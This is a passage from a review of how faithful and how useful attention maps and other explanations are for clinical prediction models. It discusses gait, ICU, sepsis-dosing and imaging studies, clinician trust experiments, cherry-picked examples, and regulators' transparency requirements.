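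A simpler possible explanation is that a stroke changes how both feet move, in which case either sensor may be enough and training could settle on the right one by chance. Sadeghsalehi reports narrow confidence intervals, such as 65.7% to 76.0% for the right foot in osteoarthritis, but they come from resampling the test recordings for a single trained model, so they don't measure how much the weights would change after retraining. Sadeghsalehi offers averaging over patients as the remedy for unstable attention, but that doesn't address variation between training runs either.

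Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could retrain the model several times and check whether it ever relies more on the left foot. They could also swap the left and right signals in the stroke patients' test recordings. The model should classify the swapped recordings as healthy if only the right foot is abnormal, but its predictions should change much less if both feet are.

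For Parkinson's disease, Sadeghsalehi proposes a smaller kit with sensors on only the head and right foot, which together received 85.4% of the model's attention. This pair is plausible because the disease affects both posture and steps. But Sadeghsalehi presents it as a hypothesis for other datasets and did not retrain a model with only those two sensors, whereas Strypsteen and Bertrand measured accuracy with the electrodes they selected. The full model is also a weak basis for choosing sensors, because it recognised only a third of the Parkinson's recordings in a test set with four patients. Ye and colleagues sorted the gait recordings into eight groups with 97.2% accuracy, but they used all four sensors, so their result does not show whether two would be enough.

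### Organ systems over an intensive care stay

Kuznetsova and colleagues grouped the HiRID variables by organ system and used attention to combine the groups at each time step. This predicted circulatory failure better than averaging the groups did, with an AUPRC of 0.406 compared with 0.387.

In the model for respiratory failure, the lung variables received very high average attention, led by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes and the oxygen saturation of the blood. In the model for circulatory failure, the heart and blood groups ranked highest.

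These averages are plausible, but they are a weak test because one of the two leading variables is part of the definition of respiratory failure. The study defines it as a ratio below 300 mmHg between the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and the fraction of oxygen breathed in. Staff also set that fraction for patients on a ventilator, so it partly reflects their judgement, as the drugs did in the study by Kaji and colleagues.

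Kuznetsova and colleagues also plotted attention over time for individual patients. Attention focused first on the most relevant organ system, then spread more evenly, and returned to the lungs as respiratory failure became likely. They attribute the initial spread to the growing amount of information about the patient.

The way they filled gaps in the data suggests a less interesting version of that explanation. The attention over organ systems depends only on the values at the current time step, and they set any variable that staff have not yet measured to its average. Early in a stay, many organ systems would therefore contain mostly averages. Attention could spread simply because real measurements replace these averages, without the model using the patient's history. Comparing each system's attention with its share of measured variables would test this.

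The return of attention to the lungs is more interesting, but the main text gives no rule for choosing the patients. A stronger analysis would average attention at each hour before respiratory failure and compare it with the average for patients at the same point in their stay who did not develop respiratory failure. A few stays in which attention matches organ failure may not be typical, because Yeo and colleagues found weak agreement between attention and organ-failure scores across whole test sets.

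### Choosing which patients to show

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as showing one explanation while withholding others that would be preferable under an agreed criterion. The paper covers explanations of how an input would have to change to alter a decision, but researchers can be similarly selective when choosing which patients' maps to publish.

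Even a poor method will produce some maps that look medically sensible. If only 20% of its maps do, a researcher who looks through 20 patients still has a 79% chance of finding at least three for a figure. Researchers may choose these maps without intending to deceive, because a clear, sensible map is the natural choice for explaining how a method works.

Maps that make medical sense to doctors can then raise their trust in the model. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each explanation came with a very low or very high faithfulness score. On chest X-rays, the doctors' trust depended on whether the highlighted area made medical sense, not on the faithfulness score. The study was small, and the researchers invented the models and drew the highlights. Still, it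 suggests that choosing cases whose highlights make medical sense could win doctors' trust without improving the model or the explanation.

For a fair display, researchers set a rule for choosing patients before anyone looks at the maps. The simplest rule is to draw patients at random from four groups: correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and patients correctly judged to be at low risk. A display of only correct alarms leaves out the predictions a clinician most needs to question. About one in 50 next-day heart attack alarms from the model by Kaji and colleagues was correct, but the example they showed was a patient who did have a heart attack.

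The sample of maps also has to be large enough. If three randomly chosen maps all look sensible, the true share of sensible maps could still be as low as about 37%. If 30 out of 30 look sensible, the true share is probably above 90%. Researchers should report how many maps they examined and publish the ones that don't look sensible too. When the data and code are public, others can draw their own sample.

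Clinicians should also write down which measurements they expect to matter before they see the map, because almost any highlight is easy to explain afterwards. They could then rate real maps mixed with maps from other patients with the same predicted risk, without knowing which are which. If the other patients' maps score just as well, the real maps look sensible because they show what is typical of such patients, not anything specific to the prediction. If the real maps score higher, they are plausible for the individual patient, but not necessarily faithful.

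## Studies of clinicians who are shown the selections

A highlighted map is meant to help a clinician at the bedside decide what to do about a prediction. In the PhysioNet record of the 53-year-old man, a highlight on the mean arterial pressure of 251 would give a nurse a reason to check the sensor before anyone acted on an alarm. If a sepsis alarm came with a highlight on an antibiotic order, the doctor who wrote the order would see that the alarm added little to what they already knew. If the display highlighted a lactate value at hour 30 that forward-filling had copied from hour 1, the sensible response would be to take another blood sample.

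These uses depend on the selections being faithful. Suppose a model raises an alarm because oxygen saturation is falling, but the display marks an impossible blood pressure reading. The nurse may then fix the sensor and dismiss a correct alarm. Even a faithful display helps only if clinicians notice the highlights, interpret them correctly and make better decisions as a result.

### What clinicians asked for

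Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in training. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included an imagined case. In the intensive care case, a model predicted an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. In the emergency case, a model gave a high-risk score to a patient who seemed well.

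The clinicians wanted to know which variables contributed to a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. Those in intensive care also wanted to see which change in the patient's condition had led to the prediction, which is close to asking for selected time steps and sensors. They were interested in how certain the model was and what information it lacked. The clinicians thought explanations that show similar past patients would help with difficult diagnoses but not with urgent decisions.

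Clinicians also wanted explanations they could act on. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that highlighting a patient's age doesn't help if the next step is the same at any age. This preference can conflict with faithfulness. If the model relied heavily on age, a display that left it out would be easier to act on but would misrepresent the basis for the prediction.

The clinicians saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. This use is risky because a plausible selection will convince people even if it doesn't reflect how the model made its prediction.

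Ten people at one children's hospital can't represent the profession, and most of them already knew about clinical machine learning. They were also reacting to hypothetical tools, and what people ask for may not improve their decisions. Tonekaboni and colleagues list RETAIN among the methods that could meet the demand for explanations over time, but warn that attention can be inconsistent. They propose that an explanation should change when the prediction changes and stay the same when the model's design changes in ways that have no clinical meaning. The attention weights in Yadav and Subbian's thousand retrained models would fail the second requirement, since the models differed only in their random starting values.

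### The dispute over explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to produce justified trust, transparency or protection against bias for decisions about individual patients. They think explanations can be useful for studying how a model behaves in general. For a single patient, however, users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense and have to rely on intuition. A doctor who recognises the highlighted measurement may take it as confirmation of the prediction, although nobody has checked whether the prediction is right. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use.

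Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in the same year. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they say that explanations added afterwards give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. When a heat map marks a kidney, the doctor recognises a kidney, but the model may have responded to something else in the same area. Variables in a patient record have clear meanings, so if the display marks body mass index and glucose, a clinician can consider whether those values support the prediction.

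Cinà and colleagues add that doctors already combine conflicting test results, and can treat an explanation as one more piece of evidence. A doctor might reject a low predicted risk because the explanation shows that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. Clinicians who notice such problems can also report them, which may reveal a fault that affects many patients. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace clinical validation, and think training can make users less likely to misread them.

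The reply is convincing for a variable such as body mass index, but less so for a grid of repeated measurements. A highlight on a white cell count doesn't show whether the model used the result, the trend or the fact that someone ordered the test at 4 am, so a doctor who understands the test may still misunderstand how the model used it. EEG and gait signals are closer to images, because a single sample of voltage or acceleration means little without the pattern around it. A clinician may recognise a seizure-like spike in a highlighted window even though the network responded to muscle noise.

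Ghassemi and colleagues expect explanations to create unjustified confidence, while Cinà and colleagues expect clinicians to use them to catch errors. Experiments can test both expectations.

### Prescribing for sepsis with an explanation

Two groups tested this with the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. For each four-hour block of a stay, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states (groups of patients with similar measurements). It recommends the treatment that past records suggest would give patients in that state the best chance of survival. Nobody knows the correct dose for a given patient, so neither experiment could measure whether the explanations improved treatment.

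Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed both drugs for 12 patients from a pool of 24. For some patients the doctors saw only the record. For others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The researchers then measured how far the average doses for the same patient differed from those of doctors who saw only the record:

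| Added information | Difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressor (μg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Only the two AI conditions differed significantly from the record alone. The recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, and the explanation had no measurable additional effect. These figures include changes in either direction, so they measure the influence on prescribing but not whether doctors moved towards a better dose.

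The explanation was a list of five variables with no time steps, and it explained the model poorly. The AI Clinician assigns a patient to the state whose average values are closest overall. Nagendran and colleagues listed the variables on which the patient was closest to the average of the chosen state. Suppose there are only two states, both with an average temperature of 37.0 °C, but with average lactates of 2 and 6. A patient with a temperature of 37.0 °C and a lactate of 5 belongs in the second state because of the lactate. The list would put temperature first because the patient's temperature matches the average exactly, even though temperature can't distinguish the two states.

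This may be why several doctors said the listed variables didn't seem physiologically plausible. The result is weak evidence against explanations in general, because the doctors may have been right to ignore this one.

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, used SHAP, a better-known method. They applied it to a separate classifier that they trained to recognise each state. A chart showed the five variables that contributed most and how far the patient's values were from average. Twenty-four intensive care clinicians each treated four patients while thinking aloud. They had no AI for the first patient, a written recommendation for the second, the recommendation and the SHAP chart for the third, and a ranking of alternative treatments for the fourth.

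Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with the written recommendation alone, and reported a boost to their confidence that was 1.08 points larger. But their choices matched the AI's recommendation on both drugs about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they had no AI. Each condition had only 24 decisions, so this was a difference of two decisions, and the study could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so some of the higher ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the system.

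The recordings show influence from the AI that a simple agreement rate misses. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, two accepted some part of every recommendation, and three either accepted each recommendation whole or overruled it. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. For example, they might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, or agree with a treatment but delay it.

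The chart left some clinicians with new questions. One had expected the recommendation to depend on central venous pressure, found blood urea nitrogen on the chart instead, and spent extra effort guessing why. Another rejected a recommendation after failing to see why low urea nitrogen should favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart could not have explained this, because it covered only the patient's assignment to a state, and the treatment for that state was chosen in a separate step.

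Eleven of the clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of whether raising the patient's legs improved circulation. This fits the idea that highlights could help people decide what to check next, but neither experiment let the clinicians gather more information.

Both studies also show why researchers shouldn't rely on clinicians' ratings of usefulness. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, the ratings rose while agreement with the AI stayed the same. In Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely.

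### When the advice is unsafe or biased

An explanation may matter most when the model is wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians in a simulated intensive care unit changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI recommendation. Highlights should ideally help clinicians reject dangerous recommendations and accept the rest.

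Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, had 19 intensive care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin. The researchers invented safe and unsafe AI recommendations and showed each with four explanations at once, one of them a list of important variables. Physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Fixations on each explanation rose only from 75 to 94, and the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

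The physicians' final vasopressor doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, which suggests they recognised many of the dangerous doses. The recommendation itself may have been enough to alert them. Because no real model produced the advice, the experiment could test whether physicians looked at explanations but not whether a faithful explanation would have helped.

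The largest of these experiments used images. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

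Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians made the correct diagnosis about 73% of the time without AI. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in older patients.

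At those rates, an unexplained model would do more harm than good if it were biased in this way for more than about one patient in five:

$$\frac{2.9}{2.9 + 11.3} \approx 0.20$$

The heat maps failed even though their highlights pointed to the fault. A faithful selection can therefore fail to protect a patient if the clinician doesn't understand what it implies. To recognise the bias in this case, a clinician had to notice a highlight on the bones, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia.

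A display based on a patient record could list age as the most important input. If Cinà and colleagues are right, clinicians should find that easier to question. But they may accept it, because older people do get pneumonia more often. Repeating the experiment with a biased time-series model would show which happens.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes another imaging study in which heat maps added little. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

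Researchers can also test whether an explanation's content matters by replacing it with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes ten cases in which clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, and finally saw an explanation in which the researchers had shuffled the variables and their contributions. The clinicians did not know the explanation was false. If shuffled explanations raise confidence or change doses as much as real ones, clinicians are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

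Experts had first reviewed the shuffled items to make sure that none resembled a plausible but rare case. The false explanations were therefore medically implausible as well as unfaithful, and a clinician could reject them using medical knowledge alone. The study therefore doesn't test whether clinicians would notice an explanation that makes medical sense but misrepresents the model.

The sepsis studies listed variables, and the imaging studies marked areas of a picture. Neither marked particular hours of particular measurements. Their results may still be a useful warning to developers of time-and-sensor maps, which take more effort to read than a list of five variables.

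### Expert ratings of attention maps

Many studies ask clinicians to rate the maps instead of testing the clinicians' decisions. *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (Zhao, Hu and Fang, 2026) presents a model that predicts risks for people with rare diseases during rehabilitation. Its example map covers 12 weeks and four kinds of data: physiological indicators, laboratory results, clinical notes and functional assessments. The map can therefore show that laboratory results received more weight in week 3, but not which test did.

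Twelve rehabilitation specialists rated 100 randomly chosen attention maps from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Consistency with medical knowledge | 4.01 |
| Clinical relevance | 3.82 |
| Usefulness for deciding what to do | 3.54 |
| Potential to mislead (lower is better) | 2.31 |

Because the maps were chosen at random, these ratings are more informative than ratings of a few hand-picked maps would be. The specialists also reported that some maps emphasised unexpected features with no clear clinical justification. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the maps often look sensible but do not consistently explain enough to change a clinician's reasoning substantially, and that users should interpret attention weights cautiously. They are less careful in their discussion, where they write that the weights offer a "transparent rationale" for the predictions.

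The score for potential to mislead is the hardest to interpret, because a specialist cannot judge whether a map misrepresents the model without knowing what the model used. An unfaithful map that agrees with medical knowledge would probably get a low score, although it is the kind most likely to deceive people.

Every rating of this kind has the same problem. A clinician who sees only the patient's record, the predicted risk and the map can't tell whether the model used a highlighted lactate value or the time of the blood test, so an unfaithful map can be rated as highly as a faithful one. High ratings therefore show only that the map looks plausible, even when many experts take part and agree closely. The same applies to the ratings that four clinicians gave concept labels for Yeo and colleagues.

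Clinicians' approval is still worth measuring, because they can tell developers when a map is unreadable, arrives too late or highlights something nobody can act on. But a developer who keeps changing a display until clinicians like it may make it less faithful to the model.

Comparing rankings with clinical opinion has the same limits as comparing individual maps with it. Sheikhalishahi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023), in *An interpretable deep learning model for time-series electronic health records*, predicted delirium, a state of acute confusion, in 22,840 intensive care patients from two databases. Their network has one attention layer for variables and another for time steps. They also tried effective attention, which removes the part of the attention weights that cancels out when the layer multiplies them by the content.

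One delirium study compared its model's ten highest-ranked variables with published research, clinical experience and three other explanation methods, and reported that the model captured most of the important variables. However, critical care clinicians had helped choose all 21 inputs for their relevance to delirium, so any ten picked at random would also have looked reasonable.

Chance also explains much of the agreement with other methods. Two random selections of ten variables from 21 share 4.8 on average. Counting the variables in the published rankings, over both databases and both prediction settings, gives the following overlap with the top ten from integrated gradients:

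| Method | Variables shared, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 8.8 |
| Guided backpropagation, a gradient method | 8.5 |
| Effective attention | 5.8 |
| Ordinary self-attention | 5.3 |
| Random selection | 4.8 |

The three other methods largely agree with one another, while agreement for both kinds of attention is close to chance. This result is much less favourable to attention than Sheikhalishahi and colleagues suggest, and comparing the rankings with clinical opinion would not have revealed it. The result doesn't prove that the attention rankings are unfaithful, because methods can agree and still be wrong.

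### What regulators ask developers to disclose

Regulators want explanations partly so that clinicians can question a model. In their anaesthesiology review, Wang and colleagues say that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI for medical decision support as high-risk and requires it to be transparent and explainable. They say the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) framework for medical software similarly requires performance that people can interpret and audit. Malcom and Smith describe FDA guidance that calls for the logic of such tools to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review the reasoning behind a result.

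A highlighted map can serve that purpose only if it is faithful, because an unfaithful map does not show the clinician the model's reasoning. Developers who offer maps as a form of disclosure should therefore publish faithfulness tests of the installed model alongside any clinician ratings.

Showing clinicians an explanation also doesn't establish that patients benefit. Wang and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and found no prospective trial that compared AI with and without explanations on outcomes around surgery. They point out that anaesthetists already rely on devices whose workings they can't inspect, such as pulse oximeters, when there is enough evidence of benefit. A trial of time-and-sensor maps would need to give both groups the same predictions and show the maps to only one, so that any difference in patients' outcomes came from the maps.
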